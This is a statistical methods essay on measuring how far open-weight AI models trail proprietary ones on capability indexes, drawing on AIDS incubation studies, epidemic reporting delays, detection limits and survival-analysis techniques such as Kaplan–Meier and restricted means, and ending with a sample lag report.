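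Roberts and Dangerfield (1991), in *System Dynamics and Statistics*, fitted four curves to 2,093 American AIDS cases from transfusions given between 1978 and 1988. Even with more patients, the estimated number of infected transfusions before March 1985, when American blood banks began screening all blood, still depended on which curve they used.

| Assumed curve | Mean delay | Squared error (lower is better) | Implied infected transfusions |
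|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 8.9 years | 3,315 | 2,016 |
| Erlang, type 2 | 19.8 years | 3,334 | 3,506 |
| Erlang, type 3 | 10.9 years | 3,436 | 1,890 |
| Normal | 14.3 years | 4,250 | 8,715 |

The first two curves fit almost equally well, yet one mean is more than twice the other, because the data were consistent with either many infections with long delays or few infections with short ones. Roberts and Dangerfield provisionally preferred the 19.8-year curve, because the Weibull curve implied barely more infections than the 1,986 that had already led to reported cases. The preferred curve has a median of about 16.6 years, well above the later figure for any age group. *Transfusion-associated AIDS cases in Europe* (1991) had the same problem, with an adult median that ranged from 6.5 to 11 years depending on the curve and the last year of diagnoses included.

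Ward, Bush and colleagues (1989), in *The natural history of transfusion-associated infection with human immunodeficiency virus*, started with infected donors and traced 694 people who had received their blood, whether or not they were ill. They followed 101 infected recipients for a median of 55 months, by which time 43 had AIDS. From this they estimated that 49% would develop AIDS within seven years of infection, with a 95% interval from 36% to 62%. This estimate was more useful than one based on two thousand patients collected at diagnosis, because it also counted infected people who had not developed AIDS.

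Capability records have the same advantage at the late end. The leader's crossing is public whether or not a follower ever matches it, so an analyst can count the open lags and see how long each has lasted. Leaving them out would limit the record to completed lags, much as a list of diagnosed patients omits people not yet diagnosed.

The early end is more like the part of the AIDS data that Roberts and Dangerfield discarded. They removed 870 records with no transfusion date and 51 with a transfusion before 1978. They had already removed the cases diagnosed before 1982, so each of the 51 had an apparent delay of more than four years. Removing the 51 may have been right, since HIV was rare among blood donors before 1978 and some of these patients had probably caught it in another way, but any genuine delays among them were long.

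In the large joint analysis, people infected before 1983 seemed to survive longer than those infected later. The researchers suspected that this difference was not real, because the earlier infections happened before HIV was discovered and the studies may have missed some deaths. Missed deaths would make the delay from infection to death look too long.

The AIDS case carries over only in part, because errors in the average affected AIDS estimates more than they affect AI forecasts. AIDS researchers used the delay to work back from diagnoses to infections, and in one of Panjer's models, raising the mean from 6.4 to 8.2 years raised the estimate of infected Americans from 858,000 to 1,548,000. When an analyst simply adds an average lag to a release date, a two-month error in the average moves the forecast by two months.

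Second, Roberts and Dangerfield had to estimate what share of infected people would ever develop AIDS, and their best fits ranged from 72% to 100%. Some capability lags may also never close, for example if testers retire a benchmark before an open-weight model reaches the top scores. The average of all lags then has no definite value. A figure like Ward and colleagues' 49% within seven years is still meaningful, because it doesn't depend on what happens to the remaining cases after that.

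### Delays in a growing epidemic

Suppose the number of people falling ill doubles every week. Half of them get a test result after one week and half after three, so the true average delay is two weeks. If 800 people fell ill last week, 200 fell ill three weeks ago. This week's results go to 400 people who waited one week and 100 who waited three, and their average delay is 1.4 weeks. If cases were halving every week instead, the proportions would reverse and the average would be 2.6 weeks.

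Park, Akhmetzhanov and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating epidemiological delay distributions for infectious diseases*, compare a growing epidemic to a growing population. A growing population has more young people than you would expect from its death rates alone, and a growing epidemic likewise has a high proportion of recent cases.

Grouping patients by the week they fell ill gives the right average, two weeks, once all the results are in. If the analyst uses only the results available today, the mean is again 1.4 weeks, because 800 of the patients who have fallen ill so far got a result after one week and 200 got one after three. Park and colleagues show that the two errors are always equivalent under steady exponential growth.

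They therefore advise correcting for growth or for missing results, but usually not both. In the example, counting each three-week delay four times brings the mean back to two weeks. Applying that correction twice, once for each error, would give 2.6 weeks.

For COVID-19, the error could have made quarantines too short. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* cites an estimate from early 2020 of the time between infection and symptoms. Correcting for missing cases raised the mean from 3.49 days to 4.69. Based on the uncorrected estimate, a 10-day quarantine would have caught 99% of cases, but after the correction, catching that share would have taken 14 days. When an epidemic grows fast and delays are long, the estimated mean can be up to 50% too short.

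The same guidance recommends publishing the estimates with and without the correction, so that readers can see how much the correction changes them. It also recommends publishing the epidemic curve, which plots new cases over time. For capability lags, the equivalent is a plot of the number of thresholds the leader crossed each month. It would show whether the leader had sped up, which can lower a follower-date average by itself.

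This effect of growth is probably small in capability records. HIV infections doubled about seven times during one average delay, by Panjer's figures, while the leader's pace on the ECI has not quite doubled once, if Epoch AI's 90% acceleration is right. If lags average seven months with a standard deviation of four, and the leader's crossings double every year, the gamma formula implies that grouping by follower date would shorten the average by 0.8 months. The missing leader dates of the first year can distort the average much more.

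When a first event is known only to have happened before a certain day, Park and colleagues suggest setting a realistic earliest date, such as the start of the epidemic, and treating the event as falling between those two dates.

This is harder with AI models because a capability record begins when somebody starts testing, whereas an outbreak has a real beginning. An analyst could still set an earliest date for the leader's crossing by finding an older leading model that clearly falls short of the threshold. The lag would then have an upper bound as well as a lower one, as long as no other leading model from before that date could have passed.

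Missing dates are also easier to allow for when delays are short compared with the length of the record. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* (Harris, 2022) corrected New York City's COVID-19 counts using a method first developed for AIDS reports in the 1980s. In a record of about six weeks, the average reporting delay was 3.3 days and 87% of cases were reported within five days of diagnosis, so only the last few days needed much correction. Capability lags are much longer relative to the length of their records.

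Delays can change over time, and correcting for missing dates does not remove that change. Park and colleagues also studied the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in Sierra Leone, where reporting delays changed over time by far more than any error from missing or imprecise dates. Lags between AI models can also change, for instance when a laboratory holds its models back for longer, so a corrected average that still rises may reflect a real change.

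### Concentrations below a detection limit

A laboratory that tests river water can often say only that a pollutant is below the lowest concentration its instrument can measure. Environmental chemists have usually replaced such results with a fixed fraction of that limit, often one half. Helsel (2006), in *Fabricating data*, argues from two decades of research that this gives poor statistics. It can hide real trends and differences or produce false ones.

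The table shows both errors with invented numbers. In one river, the concentration stays constant while the laboratory's instruments improve. In the other, the concentration quadruples while the laboratory keeps the same instrument. All concentrations are in micrograms per litre, and the analyst always enters half the detection limit.

| Year | Steady river: true value | Limit | Value entered | Worsening river: true value | Limit | Value entered |
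|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2010 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 2020 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The steady river appears to become 80% cleaner and the worsening river appears not to change, because the entered values reflect changes in the instruments over time. The least sensitive instrument also produces the largest entered values, so the least informative results have the most influence on an average.

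The first day of a capability record works like a detection limit on the lag, and that limit changes every day. The lag in the constructed record was constant, but using the first day in place of the unknown leader dates made it seem to widen.

Substitution can reverse a real trend. Suppose the follower's crossings are spread evenly over each year, and the true lag is 18 months for crossings in 2023 and 12 months for those in 2024. If the record starts in January 2023, the leader dates for all the 2023 crossings are missing. Entering January 2023 for each missing date gives an average lag of 5.5 months for 2023. The 2024 average is correct at 12 months, so the lag appears to have more than doubled when it actually fell by a third.

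Chemists have one advantage: they can limit the error when they substitute a value for a concentration below the detection limit. The true concentration must lie between zero and the limit, so half the limit is wrong by at most half the limit. A lag of "at least 12 months" has no upper limit. Increasing every lower bound by half would be as arbitrary as using the bound itself, and the size of the error would still be unknown.

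Some comparisons in chemistry have found that substituting certain values for low results gives acceptable averages, provided the analyst knows exactly how the laboratory treated those results. But when more than about 70% of the values are below the limit, no method estimates the average well. In the constructed record, 18 of the 24 lags that closed in 2023 (75%) had no leader date, so a better formula would not give a reliable average for that year.

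Helsel concludes that substitution should be rare and is generally unacceptable in research, because better methods exist. He gave similar advice in a 2022 lecture, *Two Things I've Learned in 43 Years of Environmental Statistics*. Most of the methods in his *Nondetects and Data Analysis* (2005) come from survival analysis, which medical and industrial researchers developed to analyze lengths of time. Chemists had to adapt these methods to concentrations, but lags don't need that step because they are already lengths of time.

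Substitution can also cause errors when both ends of the range are known. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* advises against entering the midpoint of the range because this may bias the results. Entering the 15th for a crossing dated only to the month would usually change the lag very little, but entering the midpoint of a year-long range could change it by up to six months.

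### Patients and model releases

Most of the medical methods assume that one delay is largely independent of another, which is not quite true even for patients. Ward and colleagues grouped infected recipients by how soon their blood donor had developed AIDS. Four years after infection, 49% of those with a fast-progressing donor had AIDS, compared with 4% of those with a slow-progressing one. Park and colleagues left out delays that depend on each other in this way, such as those of several people infected by the same person.

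Capability lags depend on each other much more. If one open-weight release matches the same closed model on ten benchmarks, the ten lags are identical, because they all run between the same two release dates. *How far behind are open models?* counts each pair of models only once per benchmark, but the same pair can still appear on many benchmarks.

This makes averages less certain than they would be if every lag were independent. Suppose lags vary with a standard deviation of four months. The standard error of an average, which measures its likely chance error, would be 0.4 months for 110 independent lags. It would be 0.9 months if the 110 lags came from only 20 pairs of models, with each pair counted about equally often, and at least 2.3 months for the three Chinese lags that closed in 2023.

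The AI lags also share errors in their dates. A wrong infection date for one patient hardly changes the average for two thousand patients. But all three of those Chinese lags start from GPT-4's release, so if GPT-3.5 had already reached the three levels at its launch, all three would be 3.4 months too short, and averaging them would not reduce the error.

Fitting a curve to fill in the missing part of a capability record is therefore risky. Roberts and Dangerfield had data on 2,093 patients and still could not use the quality of the fit to choose between means of 8.9 and 19.8 years. A curve fitted to twenty pairs of models would be even weaker evidence about lags longer than the record can show.

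## How to report a lag when dates are missing

An analyst who can't recover a missing date can still report what the other dates prove. The procedure has four steps and needs only counting:

1. State the first and last day of the record, the thresholds, and the rule for deciding when a model has crossed one.
2. List the lag at every threshold as exact, as "at least x months" or as unknown. Never enter the first or last day of the data as a crossing.
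3. Mark the years whose averages missing dates could distort.
4. Give the number of closed and open lags beside every average.

### Stating the rule

The rule has to specify which release date counts. Willison reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Raschka gives a lag of 64 days, counted to the day the weights came out. Counting to the October launch instead would make it 52 days.

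The choice affects gaps in points even more. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, it ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, 12 points behind the leader, and noted that the weights were not out yet. The best models that anyone could download were 26 points behind.

A report should also give the index version and the models' settings. The open-weight gap is 12 points on v5 but was 3 on v4.3, the previous version. Claude Opus 5.5 leads v5 with 58 points at its highest effort setting. At its lowest, which costs a tenth as much per task, it scores 35, only 3 points more than the best downloadable models. The Progress Index avoids ambiguity about settings because Artificial Analysis shows each model's highest-scoring one.

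On the ECI, the rule for ties matters most, since it can change the average open-weight lag from four months to six. Analysts should also keep a dated copy of the scores they used, because Epoch AI may revisit the two reference scores that set the ECI's scale, and a new scale would shift every threshold given in points.

### Listing, marking and counting

The charts in *How far behind are open models?* are a good template for the list. They have one row for each threshold, with a marker for each group's first crossing, and the analysts publish their reasons for rejecting a row. But the charts use the same grey for duplicates, rows with a doubtful first model, and lags that are still open. An open lag is evidence rather than a problem with the data, so it should have its own label and the number of months it has run so far.

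Thresholds that both groups crossed before the record began also belong in the list, marked "unknown". Their lags can't be included in an average, but readers need to see how many there are.

In the third step, the analyst has to choose and publish a longest plausible lag, D. The rule derived earlier implies that averages by follower date are unreliable in the first D months of the record, and averages by leader date are unreliable in the last D months. A chart can show those periods in grey.

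The counts in the fourth step show how few lags some averages are based on. In the constructed record, where half the lags are 6 months and half are 18, the false 2023 average by follower date would read "6 months (6 lags with both dates, 18 with an unknown leader date)". The 2025 average by leader date would read "10 months (18 closed lags, 6 open for 12 to 17 months)". Few readers who saw these counts would mistake either average for the true one. An analyst who groups lags by follower date should give the number of open lags once, for the last day of the record.

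### What the dates prove on their own

When some lags are still open, meaning they have no end date yet, the median can be known exactly even if the mean can't. Suppose five lags are 3 months, 4 months, 7 months, at least 8 months and at least 12 months. The median is 7 months however long the last two turn out to be, while the mean could be anything from 6.8 months up. This works only if the open lags have already run for longer than the median. If the fourth lag were "at least 2 months", it could turn out to be 3 months or 30, so the median could be anything from 4 to 7 months.

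The economist Charles Manski developed a general approach to missing data. The analyst first works out the range of answers consistent with the data, assuming nothing about the missing values, then adds assumptions one at a time and shows how much each one narrows that range.

Without assumptions about the missing lags, the mean has a lower limit but no upper one, because a single missing lag could be any length. A share always has both limits, because it can't be below 0% or above 100%. In the constructed record, the leader opened 24 lags in 2026. By the end of the year, 6 had closed within six months, 6 had run for six months or more without closing, and 12 were too recent to tell. The share that closes within six months must therefore be between 25% and 75%, and the true share is 50%.

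To get an upper limit for the mean, the analyst must assume a maximum lag. The table uses a maximum of 24 months and groups the lags of the constructed record by follower date. Each lag with an unknown leader date counts at its lower bound in the lower limit and as 24 months in the upper limit.

| Year | Lags with both dates | Leader date unknown | Mean of lags with both dates | Limits for the true mean |
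|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 | 18 | 6 months | 4.9 to 19.5 months |
| 2024 | 18 | 6 | 10 months | 11.1 to 13.5 months |
| 2025 | 24 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2026 | 24 | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |

The limits for 2023 are so wide that the lag could have grown or shrunk since then, so the data don't support the apparent doubling from 6 months to 12. For 2024, the ordinary average of 10 months lies outside the limits, so it must be wrong whatever the missing dates are. The upper limits depend heavily on the assumed maximum. If that maximum were 36 months, they would be 28.5 months for 2023 and 16.5 months for 2024.

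### The Kaplan–Meier estimate, step by step

Older lags show what usually happens next to open ones, but limits don't use this information. If half of all lags close at six months, a lag that has been open for two months probably has about an even chance of closing then too. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier turned this idea into a standard method of survival analysis in 1958.

The method is simplest to apply to lags that began inside the record. In the constructed record, the leader opens two lags a month, or 96 over 48 months. By December 2026, 72 of these have closed and 24 are still open.

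No lag closed before six months, so the first step is to count the lags that had run for at least six months, which statisticians call the number at risk. This count excludes the 12 lags that began after June 2026, because they had not run that long. Of the 84 lags at risk, 42 closed at six months, so the estimated share still open after six months is 42/84, or 50%.

The next lags closed at 18 months. Of the 42 lags that remained before then, 12 began between July 2025 and June 2026 and had run for only 6 to 17 months when the record ended. These 12 drop out too, leaving 30 at risk, all of which closed.

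| Length of lag | At risk | Closed at this length | Share of those at risk that stayed open | Share of all lags still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 84 | 42 | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 30 | 30 | 0% | 50% × 0% = 0% |

At each length, the analyst multiplies the share of lags still open by (1 − d/n), where n is the number of lags at risk at that length and d is the number that close.

The mean lag is the area under the curve of this share. All lags last for the first 6 months, which contributes 6 months, and half of them last for another 12, which contributes 12 × 50% = 6. The total of 12 months is the true mean. The 72 closed lags alone average 11 months, because 42 of them lasted 6 months and only 30 lasted 18.

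Including the open lags corrects the average even though nobody knows when they will close. Each one counts as at risk only for as long as it has run so far.

### Lags that were already running when the record began

Adding the lags from the start of the record in the same way makes the estimate too long, even though they are also known only as "at least x months".

When the constructed record begins on 1 January 2023, 24 lags are already running. Six are 6-month lags and eighteen are 18-month lags, because a long lag is more likely to be running on any given day. The analyst knows only how long each one took to close after that date. If the analyst enters these times as ordinary open lags, 12 of them raise the number at risk at six months from 84 to 96. All 12 come from 18-month lags, so the number that closed at six months stays at 42. The share still open becomes 54/96, or 56%, and the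 mean rises to 12.75 months.

The error arises because a bound at the start of the record depends on the lag itself. A bound of six months or more there can come only from a long lag. Short lags that opened at the same time either closed before the record began or have bounds below six months. At the end of the record, the time a lag has been open depends only on when the leader crossed, so lags drop out of the count regardless of their length.

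If older tests supply the leader's dates, the analyst can include these lags correctly by counting each one as at risk only from the length it had already reached when the record began. This method is called delayed entry. In the constructed record, 96 lags are then at risk at 6 months and 48 of them close, and 48 are at risk at 18 months and all close, so the mean is again 12 months. If the leader's dates remain unknown, it is safer to leave these lags out of the estimate and list their lower bounds separately.

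### Dates known only to within a range

In 1976 the statistician Bruce Turnbull published a method for values known only to lie within a range. For lags, it starts with a guess at how common each length is, uses the guess to divide each uncertain lag among the lengths it could have, and then updates the guess. It repeats the last two steps until the guess stops changing.

For example, suppose one lag is exactly 6 months, one is exactly 12, one is between 5 and 13, and one is at least 10. Two lengths, 6 and 12 months, are enough to explain these data. The analyst starts by giving each length a share of 50%. The third lag then counts as half a lag of 6 months and half a lag of 12, and the fourth counts as a full lag of 12. That makes 1.5 lags of 6 months and 2.5 of 12, so the shares become 37.5% and 62.5%. In the next round, the third lag is divided in those proportions, and the shares become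 34.4% and 65.6%. With more rounds, they settle at one third and two thirds, which gives a mean of 10 months.

The method has the same weakness as Kaplan–Meier if the width of the range depends on the lag. It also doesn't help with lags from the start of a record that are bounded only by the record's first day.

Victor De Gruttola and Stephen Lagakos extended Turnbull's method in 1989 to cases in which both dates are uncertain, which statisticians call doubly censored. They applied it to people with haemophilia who had caught HIV from blood products, where doctors knew only a period in which each infection had happened. The method jointly estimates how common each starting date is and how common each delay is.

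Suppose a follower crossed a threshold in December and the leader crossed it in either March or September, so the lag is either 9 months or 3 months. If the current estimates give March 30% of leader dates and 9-month lags 40% of all lags, the 9-month lag has a weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If they give September 70% and 3-month lags 20%, the 3-month lag has a weight of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dividing each weight by their total of 0.26 means this case counts as 46% of a 9-month lag and 54% of a 3-month lag. The calculation then repeats with updated estimates.

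A weighted average of possible lags needs many uncertain dates that don't all depend on the same unknown. The Chinese lags that closed in 2023 all depend on which American model was first at those levels. For a record like this, it is more honest to print each possible lag.

### An average up to a fixed limit

The Kaplan–Meier mean requires the longest lags to have closed. If the constructed record stopped in December 2023, the analyst would have 12 lags at risk at six months and 6 closed. The other 6 would still be open, the oldest for 11 months, and the analyst could not tell from the data when any of them might close.

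The usual solution is the restricted mean, which counts every lag longer than a chosen limit as equal to the limit. In an example where half of the true lags are 6 months and half are 18, only 6-month lags have closed so far. With a limit of 11 months, the first 6 months contribute 6 to the mean because every lag lasts at least that long, and the next 5 contribute 5 × 50% = 2.5 because only half of the lags continue. The restricted mean is 8.5 months, which matches the average of the true lags when 18 is counted as 11. The closed lags alone would average 6 months.

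The restricted mean counts every lag longer than 11 months as 11 months. Unlike the substitution that produced false trends earlier, it uses the same limit for every lag, and the report states that limit. Restricted means for two periods are comparable only if they use the same limit, which in practice is the shorter of the two follow-up times. The restricted mean also remains meaningful if some lags never close.

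### Testing the assumptions

The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that new lags follow the same distribution as old ones. Suppose the leader opens one lag a month, and each lag lasts 6 months if it opened by December 2024 and 18 months if it opened later. With data from January 2023 to December 2026, 42 lags are at risk at 6 months, and 24 of them close. At 18 months, 6 are at risk and all close. The estimated mean is 11.1 months, which is not the lag in either period.

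Separate estimates for the two periods, split by leader date, give the correct lags of 6 and 18 months. They would also have given an early warning. By the end of June 2025, all the lags from the previous year had closed on time, and none from the new period could have closed yet. From July 2025, lags from the new period would begin to pass six months without closing, a year before the first of them closed at 18 months. The split matters for real series because *How far behind are open models?* finds that the open-weight lag has grown since January 2025, so a single estimate for all years since 2023 would mix the two periods.

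Strong models often cross several thresholds at once, which creates another problem. Counting each pair of models only once per benchmark removes duplicates among closed lags, but open lags have no follower yet, so nobody knows which will be duplicates. Suppose the leader crosses four thresholds in one release, and a single follower closes two of them. Removing the duplicate leaves one closed lag and two open ones, so the share closed falls from a half to a third, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the lag would be too long.

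It is better to keep every threshold, evenly spaced, and allow for the duplication when calculating the margin of error. To do this, the analyst can repeatedly draw leader releases at random, each with all its thresholds, and recalculate the estimate each time. This still slightly understates the uncertainty, because lags from different leaders may end with the same follower.

The small number of releases is harder to overcome. The table shows how few ECI lags there are in a recent period, based on the scores and dates that Epoch AI published in May 2026. To count, a model must score at least as high as the threshold.

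| ECI threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 5.7 months |
| 150 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 months |
| 152 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | None | At least 6.3 months |
| 154 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | None | At least 5.5 months |
| 156 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | None | At least 3.2 months |
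| 158 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | None | At least 1.1 months |

Three lags are at risk at 5.7 months, and one of them closes then. Only one lag is still at risk at 8.4 months, when it closes. The Kaplan–Meier estimates are a mean of 7.5 months and a median of 8.4 months. The mean of the two closed lags alone is 7.0 months.

These figures are fragile. Both closed lags start from the same model, GPT-5, and the median depends on a single lag. GLM-5.1 missed the 150 threshold by 0.06 points on 7 April; if it had passed, the lag at that threshold would have been 8.0 months. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released on 24 April, had no score, so the lower bounds assume it would have scored below 152.

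In mid-June, GLM-5.2 closed the lag at 152 after 6.9 months. If the other scores stay as they were in May, the median lag drops from 8.4 months to 6.9 within three weeks, while the mean drops only from 7.5 to 7.2. With so few releases, the list of lags is more useful than any estimate from it. An analyst who publishes an estimate anyway should include the number at risk at each step.

### Are simple averages clearer?

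One could object that readers want a single number. A simple average is easy to check and to compare with last year's, while a range of 4.9 to 19.5 months seems uninformative. Estimates that allow for open lags also need assumptions that few readers can judge.

The objection is partly right for a long-run average. Leaving out undated lags shortens the overall mean of the constructed record by only one month in twelve. In the ECI example, the Kaplan–Meier correction adds half a month, while the choice of tie rule changes Epoch AI's own average by two months. An analyst with limited time should therefore state the tie rule before learning survival analysis.

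The objection is much weaker for yearly averages near the ends of a record. The simple average there can double even when the true lag is constant, and a wide range is better than a clear number that is wrong by half. Readers can see from the width of the range that the data can't support a trend, and ranges are narrow wherever the data are good.

Official bodies already publish ranges. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer ones. An average of 5.5 months would have hidden this difference. Ranges can also be simple enough for news coverage. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis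 finds* (2026) repeated AISI's range in full.

That range comes from a difference between tasks, and a range caused by missing dates needs a little more explanation. Readers who need one number can use the median if the data determine it, or a restricted mean with its limit stated.

### A sample report

The table applies the procedure to the open-weight releases for which Raschka gives lags on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. His plot runs from May 2024 to 3 December 2026. A model crosses a threshold when it scores at least that high. The crossing date is the day a proprietary model became publicly available or an open-weight model's weights came out.

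| Threshold | Leader's date | Follower's date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B's score | May 2024 or earlier | July 2024 | At least 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1's score | 12 September 2024 | 20 January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3's score | April 2026 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| 323 points (Claude Fable 5) | 9 June 2026 | 4 November 2026 or earlier | At most 148 days |
| 337 points (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1 September 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
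| 338 to 367 points | Between 1 September and 9 November 2026 | Not yet | Open for at least 24 days |
| 368 points (Claude Fable 5.2) | 9 November 2026 | Not yet | Open for 24 days |

Llama's lag is a lower bound because it is measured from the month the plot begins, and an older proprietary model may already have had the same score. The lags for DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 are exact only if no unlisted open-weight model reached those levels earlier. Amazon's Ergo also scores 323, but it isn't in the table because Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed that level four weeks earlier. Ergo's 175-day lag belongs in a separate series for American open-weight models. The last two rows use the date Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2.

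Four of the thresholds are the open-weight models' own scores, which pick out the shortest lag that each release closed. The mean of those four lags is at least 90 days and has no upper limit, because Llama's lag has none. Their median is between 83 and 113 days. With a D of 14 months, any yearly average by follower date would be suspect until July 2025, which covers both of the older lags. A short written version could read:

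On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, the leading open-weight models listed since January 2025 matched proprietary models that were 64 to 130 days old when the open weights were released (three lags). An earlier lag, from July 2024, was at least 71 days. Open-weight models took at most 148 days to reach Claude Fable 5's score. As of 3 December 2026, 24 days after Claude Fable 5.2 was announced, they had not reached its score.
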